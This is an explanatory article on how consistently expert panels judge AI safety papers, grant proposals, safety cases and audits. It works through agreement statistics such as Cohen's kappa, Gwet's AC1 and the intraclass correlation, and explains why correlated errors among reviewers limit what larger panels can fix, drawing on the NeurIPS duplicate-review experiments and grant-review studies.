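# How reliably expert panels judge AI safety research and audits

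## What expert panels judge in AI safety and how agreement is measured

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, and much of it depends on expert opinion. Specialists decide which research papers deserve publication and which proposals deserve funding. They also grade companies on their precautions and review safety cases, the documents in which a company argues that a new system is safe enough to release. Each time, a small group issues a verdict and other people act on it. Usually nobody learns whether a second, equally qualified panel would have reached the same verdict on the same paper, safety case or audit report.

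### The four jobs that panels do

Some panels review research, scoring papers for conferences or proposals for funders. Others grade companies, for instance on the quality of a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Others examine safety cases and risk reports. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report describes the dangers a company has found in its systems and how it handles them. Experts also judge or carry out third-party audits, in which an independent body examines a company's safety claims or practices.

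Experts have to judge whether a proposal is promising and whether the evidence in a safety case supports its conclusion, because no test can measure these things the way a benchmark measures how many questions a model gets right. Audits also need experts because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Publishing more would therefore not let outsiders judge an audit for themselves.

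Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors deep access to non-public information and the freedom to choose methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. This seems sensible, but it could also lead two competent auditors to different conclusions. They also want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, which would only benefit companies if some auditors are predictably more lenient than others. Confidentiality makes these differences harder to study. A second panel would give more people access to secrets, so duplicate audits are likely to stay rare.

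### Reliability, validity and two sorts of error

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree. Validity is the extent to which a judgement measures the quality or risk it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. Similarly, five auditors who all accept a company's description of its security without checking it may agree perfectly even if the security is poor.

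A rater is any person or system that gives a judgement, such as a reviewer, grader, assessor or auditor. A rater's scores can vary randomly, as when the same paper gets 6 out of 10 on Monday and 7 on Thursday. They can also be steadily biased, as when a rater marks every paper a point lower than everyone else does. This tendency to score low or high is usually called severity. Random variation tends to average out as ratings accumulate, but bias does not, although comparing one rater's scores with those of colleagues can reveal that rater's severity.

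A bias that the whole panel shares is worse, because comparing the members' verdicts can't reveal it. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of language models that, when used as judges, favour whichever answer is shown first. Two such judges can agree closely because they share this bias, and exposing it requires showing the answers in the opposite order. High agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a panel is right, though when members often disagree, there is good reason not to rely on any single member's verdict.

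### Agreement on a yes-or-no verdict

Suppose that two reviewers read the same 100 audit reports and call each one adequate or inadequate. The figures are hypothetical.

| | Reviewer B: adequate | Reviewer B: inadequate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer A: adequate | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Reviewer A: inadequate | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

**Percent agreement** is the share of items on which the raters give the same verdict. Here it is (80 + 5) / 100, or 85%. If Reviewer B were replaced by someone who approved every report without reading it, agreement would rise to 88%, because Reviewer A approved 88 reports.

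The University of York's statistics course page *Measurement in Health and Disease* makes the same point with an observer who always answers "no". It also cites a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate, in which pairs of members agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. Two members who each called 80% of the operations appropriate at random would agree 68% of the time, so readers can't interpret those figures without knowing how often members said "appropriate".

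**Cohen's kappa** is the agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means the agreement to expect if each reviewer kept the same approval rate but the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Both would approve a report with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656. Both would reject it with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156. Together that makes 0.7812, and so:

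kappa = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.0688 / 0.2188 ≈ 0.31

Chance would produce 78% agreement, and the reviewers exceeded that by about 7 of the roughly 22 percentage points possible. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement. It is 0 when the verdicts are unrelated, as they are for the reviewer who approves everything, and negative when raters agree less often than chance predicts.

**Gwet's AC1** has the same form but a different idea of chance. The statistician Kilem Gwet devised it as a chance-corrected measure that would stay stable when nearly all items get the same label. For two raters and two verdicts the formulas are:

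AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average share of items that the two raters put in one category. The reviewers approved 88% and 87%, so q is 0.875 and chance agreement is 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.21875. Then:

AC1 = (0.85 − 0.21875) / (1 − 0.21875) ≈ 0.81

### Why one table gives 0.31 and 0.81

Observed agreement is 85% in both calculations, so the results differ only because the two statistics estimate chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa subtracts 78 percentage points for chance, while Gwet's AC1 subtracts 22.

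Gwet assumes that raters are sure about some items and guess on others, and counts agreement as luck only when it comes from guessing. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain the derivation in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. Gwet treats a guess as a fair coin toss, so two raters agree half the time when at least one of them is guessing. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts divide, as 4q(1 − q), on the idea that an even division may hint at guessing. In the table, this gives 0.4375. By this estimate, at least one reviewer is guessing on about 44 reports, and half of those, about 22, match by luck.

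Vach and Gerke's objection is based on the fact that 2q(1 − q) is also the probability that two unrelated raters with the same approval rate will *disagree*. That is why the two chance figures, 0.78 and 0.22, add up to almost exactly 1. As one verdict comes to dominate, unrelated raters agree more often, so Cohen's deduction grows towards 1 while Gwet's shrinks towards 0, and the gap between the coefficients widens.

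Kappa and AC1 give nearly the same result when verdicts divide fairly evenly. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from Gwet's own handbook, gives an example in which one rater puts 55 of 100 subjects in a category and the other puts 40 there. Raw agreement is 75%, kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50.

How much the mix matters can be worked out from a formula that University of York gives for raters of known accuracy. Take two reviewers who are each right nine times in ten, whether or not the report is sound, and whose mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 82% of reports whatever the pile contains. Only the share of sound reports changes from row to row:

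| Reports that are truly adequate | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but kappa falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

Gwet's supporters can point to real cases. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applied both statistics to personality disorder diagnoses made by pairs of interviewers. One pair saw ten patients, agreed that nine did not have dependent personality disorder, and disagreed about the tenth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. Zero looks harsh for nine matches out of ten, but nine shared negatives are little evidence of whether the pair would recognise the disorder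 in a patient who had it.

AC1 has the opposite weakness. Vach and Gerke show that it can be high even when the ratings are unrelated. With the totals in the audit table, unrelated verdicts would give an AC1 of about 0.72, so the 0.81 is less impressive than it looks. The reviewer who approves everything without reading it would score about 0.86, higher than the reviewer who read everything.

Which figure is fairer depends partly on why one verdict dominates. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials and found two reasons. Trials that assign whole communities to treatments are rarer than trials that assign individuals. The evaluators also classified most trials as having the most common design because they lacked the expertise to recognise the less common ones. For audit reports, a low kappa is partly an effect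 of the arithmetic if most reports are sound, but it points to a real problem if reviewers pass whatever they cannot assess. The table doesn't show which is the case, so somebody has to check a sample of the reports.

For safety purposes the rejections probably matter most, and no single coefficient shows them. At least one reviewer rejected 20 of the 100 reports, and both rejected only 5. Specific agreement measures agreement on each verdict separately. The reviewers issued 175 "adequate" verdicts, of which 160 matched (91%), and 25 "inadequate" verdicts, of which 10 matched (40%). The study protocol *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, which is about rating journal policies, describes plans to report specific agreement for each type of verdict alongside a kappa statistic. Audit studies could do the same without collecting more data.

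### Scores, grades and larger panels

Many panels give marks on a scale, but plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, however close the marks are. **Weighted kappa** gives partial credit for near misses, with a larger penalty the further apart the two marks are. The analyst has to choose the penalties. In one University of York example, a health visitor and a general practitioner each rated the health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Plain kappa was 0.13. For the same ratings, weighted kappa was 0.23 with penalties proportional to the distance between the marks, and 0.35 with penalties proportional to the square of the distance. Merging the four levels into two gave an unweighted kappa of 0.31.

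The usual measure of agreement for numerical scores is the **intraclass correlation (ICC)**, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. Suppose one reviewer gives five papers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and another gives the same papers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. They rank the papers identically, but their scores always differ by two points. An ICC for consistency ignores steady differences in severity, so it is 1. An ICC for absolute agreement counts the two-point gap as error and is about 0.56. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) points out that a difference between the two ICCs is a sign of steady bias between raters. The consistency version may be enough for a panel that only has to choose the best ten papers, provided that every reviewer scores every paper. A panel that applies a pass mark needs absolute agreement,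 because a severe reviewer could fail a paper that a lenient one would pass.

Because the ICC is a share, it also depends on how much the material varies. If real differences between papers have a variance (a measure of spread) of 4 and the reviewers' errors have a variance of 1, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same reviewers judge a shortlist of similar papers, with a real variance of 1, the ICC drops to 0.5, though their errors are no larger. Kappa has the same problem because it depends on the mix of verdicts.

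**Krippendorff's alpha** is a chance-corrected measure of agreement. It allows many raters and missing scores, so it suits panels in which each member reads only some of the material. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so a value below zero means agreement is worse than chance. The analyst can treat verdicts as categories, ranks or numbers. For the audit table, alpha is about 0.32 by the formula in AgreeStat, which is close to kappa because the two measures correct for chance in nearly the same way.

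### What the labels mean and when figures compare

Authors often describe coefficients in words. In the best-known scale, from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), kappas of 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch used these labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patient records, and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Wongpakaran and colleagues present this scale alongside one they attribute to Fleiss, in which any kappa below 0.40 is "poor". The two audit reviewers' kappa of 0.31 is therefore "fair" or "poor" depending on the scale. Their AC1 of 0.81 would just reach "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Vach and Gerke object to using kappa's labels for AC1, partly because of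 differences like this one.

Papers also use different scales to interpret the ICC. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows a guideline by Koo and Li that reserves "excellent" for values above 0.9. The top band in *Clinical practice guidelines for the treatment of squamous cell carcinoma* starts at 0.75. Neither cut-off establishes how much agreement a decision to release an AI system should require.

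Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare. If kappa is 0.3 in one study and 0.6 in another, the second may have had better reviewers, or only a more even mix of good and bad material. Merging grades or changing the weights can also change the figure. An ICC for the average of several ratings is normally higher than one for a single rating, and authors do not always make clear which they are reporting. Even within a paper, "agreement" can have more than one meaning. When evaluators in Zec and colleagues' study recorded whether each trial had assigned individuals or communities, the published observed agreement was 0.842, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. Correcting for chance cannot raise a figure, so the AC1 must be based on a different measure of agreement. Most likely, 0.842 is the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed (48 of 57), while AC1 uses agreement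 between pairs, which would be about 0.895.

Sampling error can also be larger than a difference between studies. By the University of York's approximate formula, the 95% confidence interval for the audit reviewers' kappa runs from about −0.01 to 0.63. Even with a hundred reports, the interval includes both chance-level agreement and agreement that Landis and Koch would call substantial. If a study prints the full table of verdicts, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they need and its margin of error.

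## What adding reviewers can and cannot fix

When reviewers disagree, the usual remedy is to recruit more of them and average their scores. According to measurement theory, averaging more scores shrinks errors at a known rate if they differ from reviewer to reviewer, but does not reduce errors that reviewers share.

### What a score is made of

Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods for dividing the variation in scores among its causes. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module, uses essay marking as the example. One rater's score for one essay is the overall average plus separate effects for the writer, the essay prompt, the rater and each combination of these. A panel that scores whole papers or safety cases has no prompts to worry about, which leaves a simpler sum:

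score = overall average + item's true level + rater's severity + rater's reaction to this item + noise

The reaction is whatever makes a rater unusually generous or harsh towards a particular item, such as a liking for its method. It would recur if the same rater read the item again, whereas noise would not. As Stanford AIMS Lab notes, analysts can separate the two only if they have repeated scores from the same rater for the same item. An item's "true level" here means the average score it would get from every rater who might have served, which may differ from its actual quality.

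Suppose the variance of the scores is 10, of which true level contributes 2, severity 3, reactions 3 and noise 2. One rater's score then has a reliability of 2/10, or 0.2. If that rater reread everything many times and averaged the results, the noise would disappear, but reliability would rise only to 2/8, or 0.25. Adding a second rater helps more, because averaging two people's scores reduces the variance from severity and reactions as well as from noise.

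### How fast averaging works

If k raters make independent errors, averaging divides the error variance by k and leaves the true differences between items alone. The **Spearman-Brown formula** follows from this. With r as the reliability of one rater:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

When single-rater reliability r is 0.2, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. Seven raters raise it to 0.64, sixteen raise it to 0.8, and reaching 0.9 takes another twenty. An r of 0.2 is not unusually low. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, simulated panels with r from 0.15 to 0.45 because studies of grant review had found values in that range.

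The formula assumes that raters are equally reliable, respond to the same underlying quality and make unrelated errors. The first assumption can be relaxed, but the third is much harder to do without. Ellis (2023) showed that a test's reliability approaches 1 at the Spearman-Brown rate even if its questions are not interchangeable, provided they are a random sample and the errors are independent. The same reasoning should cover raters drawn at random from a large pool, although the result concerns long tests and most panels have few raters.

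A shortlist of similar items needs more raters to reach the same reliability. In a grant review demonstration from *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024), estimated reliability often falls to zero for such a list. If a shortlist cut the variance in true level from 2 to 0.5 in the example above, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 64 raters.

### Errors that reviewers share

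Let σ² be the error variance of one rater and ρ the correlation between any two raters' errors. The error variance of the average of k raters is:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. At ρ = 0.3, averaging ten raters' scores leaves 37% of one rater's error variance, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Averaging a hundred leaves just under 31%, and no panel gets below 30%.

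*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) expresses the same loss as an equivalent number of independent sources. For k raters with equal pairwise correlation ρ, this number is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, the ten raters are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth at most 3.3.

Shared errors also make a panel look more accurate than it is. If the actual quality of the items accounts for 20% of the variance in each reviewer's scores and error for the other 80%, and reviewers' errors correlate at 0.3, then two reviewers' scores will correlate at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. With that correlation, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a panel of sixteen a reliability of 0.93. Yet actual quality accounts for only 42% of the variance in the panel's average score, and even an unlimited number of reviewers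 would raise this to only 45%. The 0.93 is a correct measure of reliability, since a second panel from the same pool would give nearly the same scores, but the two panels would often be wrong in the same direction.

Experts share errors because they have similar training, read the same documents and use the same methods. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available pieces of evidence plus random error. Opinions correlate more strongly when experts weight the evidence similarly, but the correlation between the pieces of evidence turned out to be central. For example, one assessor of a safety case might read only the test results and another only the security report. If both documents depend on the same company assumption and correlate at 0.8, the assessors' opinions will also correlate at 0.8 before any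 random error is added, even though the assessors read different documents.

Experts' opinions can also correlate because the experts are all correct, so measuring shared errors requires knowing the right answers, which researchers rarely do for expert panels. They have better data on AI models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models classify the logical relation between sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models came from seven families, but their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human experts may share more or fewer errors than these models.

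Accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The best individual reviewers may therefore not make the best panel. Broomell and Budescu cite a formula by Hogarth for how well the average of several experts' judgments correlates with the truth. If three experts each correlate with the truth at 0.55 and with one another at 0.6, their average correlates with the truth at 0.64. Three slightly less accurate experts, at 0.5, reach 0.68 if they correlate with one another at only 0.3.

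*Majority rules*, a review of experiments on how people combine opinions, found that participants "robustly fail" to take correlations between advisers into account, even when the experimenters told them the correlation. Readers of a unanimous expert report probably make the same mistake.

### Who scores what

In a **crossed design**, every reviewer scores every item. If one of three reviewers marks everything two points low, every item's average drops by two-thirds of a point and the ranking stays the same. If that reviewer scores only half of the items, only those items' averages drop, so an item's rank depends partly on who reviewed it.

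When every rater scores every item, which is called crossing, differences in the raters' severity don't affect the rankings. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from an educational measurement council, uses the term "relative error" for error that affects rankings. In the earlier example, crossing removes 3 of the 8 units of error variance from the rankings. Three raters then give a reliability of 0.55 for rankings instead of 0.43, and reaching 0.8 takes ten raters instead of sixteen. Raters' reactions to particular items are still a source of error, and severity still matters when items are judged against a fixed pass mark.

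Few organisations can have every assessor read every item. A common correction shifts each assessor's scores so that all assessors have the same average, but this wrongly lowers the scores of anyone who happened to receive better items. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) recommends estimating each assessor's severity, or how harshly they score, from the items that assessors have in common. The paper simulated 15 assessors and 3,000 items scored out of 100, with severity varying as much as true quality. When two assessors read each item, plain averages missed the true value by about 10 points. Reducing this error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with plain averages, but only two or three with R. A. Fisher's older correction for severity. Weighting scores by the assessors' confidence removed about another point. The simulated scores followed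 the same model that the corrections assume, so the gain for real panels will probably be smaller.

These corrections work only if shared items link all the assessors, directly or through other assessors. Otherwise, the assessors split into groups with no items in common, and an analyst could add ten points to the estimated quality of every item in one group, make that group's assessors ten points more severe, and fit the data equally well. Third-party audits could easily have this problem. If each AI company hires its own auditor and no two auditors ever examine the same company, no calculation can show whether a company did well or had a lenient auditor.

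### Verdicts near a pass mark

Panels often have to turn scores into a decision, and decisions can be much less stable than the scores behind them. If two panels' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.8, the random error in each panel's score has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 4.5 points. The panels will then reach opposite verdicts about 2.5% of the time on an item whose true level is 10 points above the pass mark. For an item one point above it, they will disagree 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each panel tossed a coin.

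The table applies the same reasoning to a whole pool of items, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, a single rater has a reliability of 0.2, and the two panels share no errors.

| Raters on each panel | Reliability | Opposite verdicts when half of items pass | Overlap between the panels' top 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.20 | 44% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 36% | 28% |
| 7 | 0.64 | 28% | 42% |
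| 16 | 0.80 | 20% | 56% |

Even two panels of sixteen reviewers disagree on a fifth of the items, and each would reject almost half of the other's top choices. Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless, because selecting only a few top items puts the cut-off where even good panels often differ.

Bartoš and Martinková used a similar model to calculate how often a panel selects the wrong items. They showed that, under their assumptions, this rate depends only on the reliability of the panel's average and the share of items selected. By their method, if a panel with a reliability of 0.8 selects half of the items, about 15% of its choices do not belong in the top half. They treat these figures as a minimum because they assume that the raters measure the right thing.

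Extra reviewers are most useful for items near the pass mark. A panel could start with three reviewers per item and add more only when their average score falls close to that mark. This would take fewer reviews than giving every item sixteen, but it would still miss any error that all the reviewers shared.

### Reviewers with different standards

These calculations treat differences between raters as error, but some raters disagree because they apply different standards. Suppose half of a panel will accept a safety case only if tests show the model lacks a dangerous ability, while the other half will accept a dangerous ability if the company can detect and stop misuse. For a capable model with strong monitoring, the first group might give 2 out of 10 and the second 8. The average of 5 suggests a borderline case, although nobody on the panel thinks it is borderline.

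Doubling the panel would still produce a score of 5, but a more precise one. Recruiting three-quarters of the members from the second group would raise the score to 6.5, so whoever picks the panel can change the result without changing anyone's mind or making any rater less consistent.

The variance components partly reveal this sort of disagreement, which appears as a large reaction term and persists when the same people score the same items again. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a single overall score assumes a single underlying quality, and recommends separate subscores where that assumption fails. The panel could score the evidence about the model's abilities separately from the evidence about monitoring, and its members might then agree on both. Someone would still have to decide whether good monitoring makes up for a dangerous ability, which can't be determined from data on the raters'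 consistency.

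## Research papers and proposals judged by two separate panels

The most direct way to measure a panel's reliability is to have a second panel judge the same work independently, then compare their verdicts. Few organisations do this, because it doubles the reviewing. The best-known examples come from NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference where researchers often publish AI safety work. Its organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021.

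### The 2014 experiment

In 2014, NeurIPS programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence randomly picked about 170 of the conference's 1,678 submissions for review by two separate committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random. They divided the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's review, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each committee assigned at least three reviewers to a paper, and the authors replied to each set of reviews separately. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it.

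Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees reviewed the same 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, so they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on 37.5% on average.

This was close to what people had expected. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median answer in a public forecast was around 30%. The same table also showed that each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, which surprised researchers. An author who submits a paper has about a one in four chance that a second committee would decide differently, while a reader who picks a paper from the published programme has about a one in two chance of choosing one that a second committee would have rejected.

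The second figure is also less precise, because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the first committee's choices.

### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions, and many researchers complained that growth had made the reviewing noisier. That year's programme chairs repeated the experiment to find out whether it had. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and analyses 882 papers. For each duplicated paper, the programme chairs divided the reviewers afresh and put the two copies under different senior area chairs. They did not tell the committees about the experiment, and authors learned of it just before they saw their reviews.

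| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Opposite decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Opposite decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same share expected by chance | 75% | 77% |
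| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Cohen's kappa, from the counts above | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become noisier, and kappa was almost the same in both years.

The 23.0% disagreement rate may be slightly too low. It counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%. Some authors also put more effort into defending whichever copy had the better reviews. For 50 papers, they replied only to the reviewers of that copy, so the two committees did not always have the same information.

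But many of these disagreements were mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as borderline if it might go the other way. The rate of opposite decisions falls to 16.0% if a borderline acceptance counts as consistent with a rejection, and a borderline rejection counts as consistent with an ordinary acceptance.

The correlation between the committees' scores is enough to explain why half of the accepted papers would change. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top quarter, a correlation of 0.55 means the committees will share about 51% of their choices, which is almost exactly what happened in 2014.

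A more selective conference would be more arbitrary. In 2021 the committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlights", which give papers extra prominence, and agreed on only 3. If NeurIPS had accepted only these papers, each committee would have rejected about 89% of the other's choices, which is 8% better than chance. The committees may have disagreed partly because the people choosing talks also considered how many attendees would be interested.

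### Why the committees disagreed

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. They received feedback on 99 of these 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the chair think the other committee had been right.

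Some pairs of committees disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how serious its limitations were. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. These cases matter most for safety reviews, because the committee that found the error was presumably right and averaging the two verdicts would have hidden the problem. The organisers accepted papers that either committee had approved, except for four that they considered fatally flawed. A panel that reviews safety cases could also let one well-supported objection outweigh several favourable scores.

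Unanimous judgments were not reliable either. For 24 papers, every member of one committee wanted to accept the paper and every member of the other wanted to reject it.

Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts: 1.28 from the submission's true level, 0.24 from reviewer severity, and 1.27 from each reviewer's individual opinion of the submission. Severity was only about 9% of the total, so correcting for it could not have helped much. With severity removed, about half of the remaining variance came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

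They regard this 50% as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees, but the 50% is for a single reviewer, whereas the correlation compares averages of at least three. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages from two sets of three such reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for one reviewer. Huang gets a similar figure for 2021, 0.26 to 0.32 depending on the size of the committees. A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee read one another's reviews and discuss the paper, so they come to share errors that a separate committee does not. If so, agreement within a panel overstates how well that panel would agree with another.

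More time and expertise might not stop panels from disagreeing. In a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time, even though they knew the papers better than almost any reviewer would.

### Whether scores predicted citations

The committees could have agreed more often and still been wrong, and Cortes and Lawrence argue that more agreement is not always desirable. If some errors are unavoidable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, because otherwise every committee would reject the same kind of good paper.

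To test the scores against an outside measure, they counted how often other researchers had cited each paper in the seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

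Part of this difference arises because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which lowers any correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, the relation that gives a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would give only about 0.15 among the accepted quarter. The actual correlation was even lower, so the scores may also have been less informative about the strongest papers, but a gap of two standard errors is not conclusive.

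Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The evidence for this comes from the citations, not from the agreement between committees. The second committee upheld about 83% of rejections but only half of acceptances. Committees deciding at random would have upheld 75% and 25%, because most papers are rejected, so the real committees disagreed about a third less often than chance would predict for both rejections and acceptances.

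Citations measure influence on other researchers, which is only one aspect of quality. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that they leave out use in industry and public policy. Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic and how clearly the paper is written. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with citations and predicted them better than quality scores did, possibly because reviewers feel more confident about clear papers. A careful safety paper showing that a popular method fails could be very useful even if few people cite it, and critics can add to a flawed paper's citations. The weak correlations show that the scores predicted influence poorly, but a score could still be a fair judgement of whether the work was sound.

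### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published another large duplicate review of conference papers since 2021. Huang, writing in October 2026, calls the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning conference review, also starts from these two experiments. ICML, another large machine learning conference, ran a randomised experiment in 2026, but it was about reviewers' use of AI (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026).

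Huang uses public scores from ICLR, a third machine learning conference, to estimate what a duplicate review would find. The data cover 36,113 papers submitted to the 2017 to 2025 conferences. Huang separates differences between papers from noise among reviewers, works out how average scores translate into acceptances, and then simulates two committees for each paper. By this estimate, the committees would make opposite decisions on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over those years even though submissions grew about 24-fold.

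These figures are probably too low. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, assuming four reviewers per committee, it predicted a disagreement rate of 21.9%, but the actual rate was 26.6%. The model may underestimate disagreement because it attributes agreement produced by discussion to the paper's quality and leaves out random variation in area chairs' decisions. Huang describes the main results as exploratory.

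*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) makes a simpler comparison, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. When independent reviewers' scores ranked the same pair of papers, the rankings matched 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a reliability of roughly a third for one reviewer, close to the values implied by the NeurIPS experiments.

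### Grant applications and research proposals

Grant reviewers might agree even less, since they judge work that hasn't been done yet. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published an experiment that copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 real applications and found no agreement among reviewers of the same application, either in their ratings or in their written comments. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the experiment shows only that reviewers could not separate good applications from slightly better ones, and they might still have recognised a bad one.

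Reviewers also agreed less about stronger applicants in a two-phase grant competition. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* reports an ICC for ratings of 0.54 in the first phase and 0.25 in the second, which only about a third of applicants reached. Reviewers judged different criteria in the second phase, so the narrower field may not fully explain the drop.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. As with the NeurIPS rejections, this is partly because reviewers agree more easily on the more common verdict. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than pairs with less.

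In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed the largest recent dataset, 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for an application's average score was between 0.50 and 0.65, depending on the funder. Earlier studies they cite found an ICC of 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer, so a panel would need 6 to 15 reviewers for its average score to reach 0.75. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how far reviewers departed from their colleagues, so removing the few who often disagree with the others would change little. Reviewers chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

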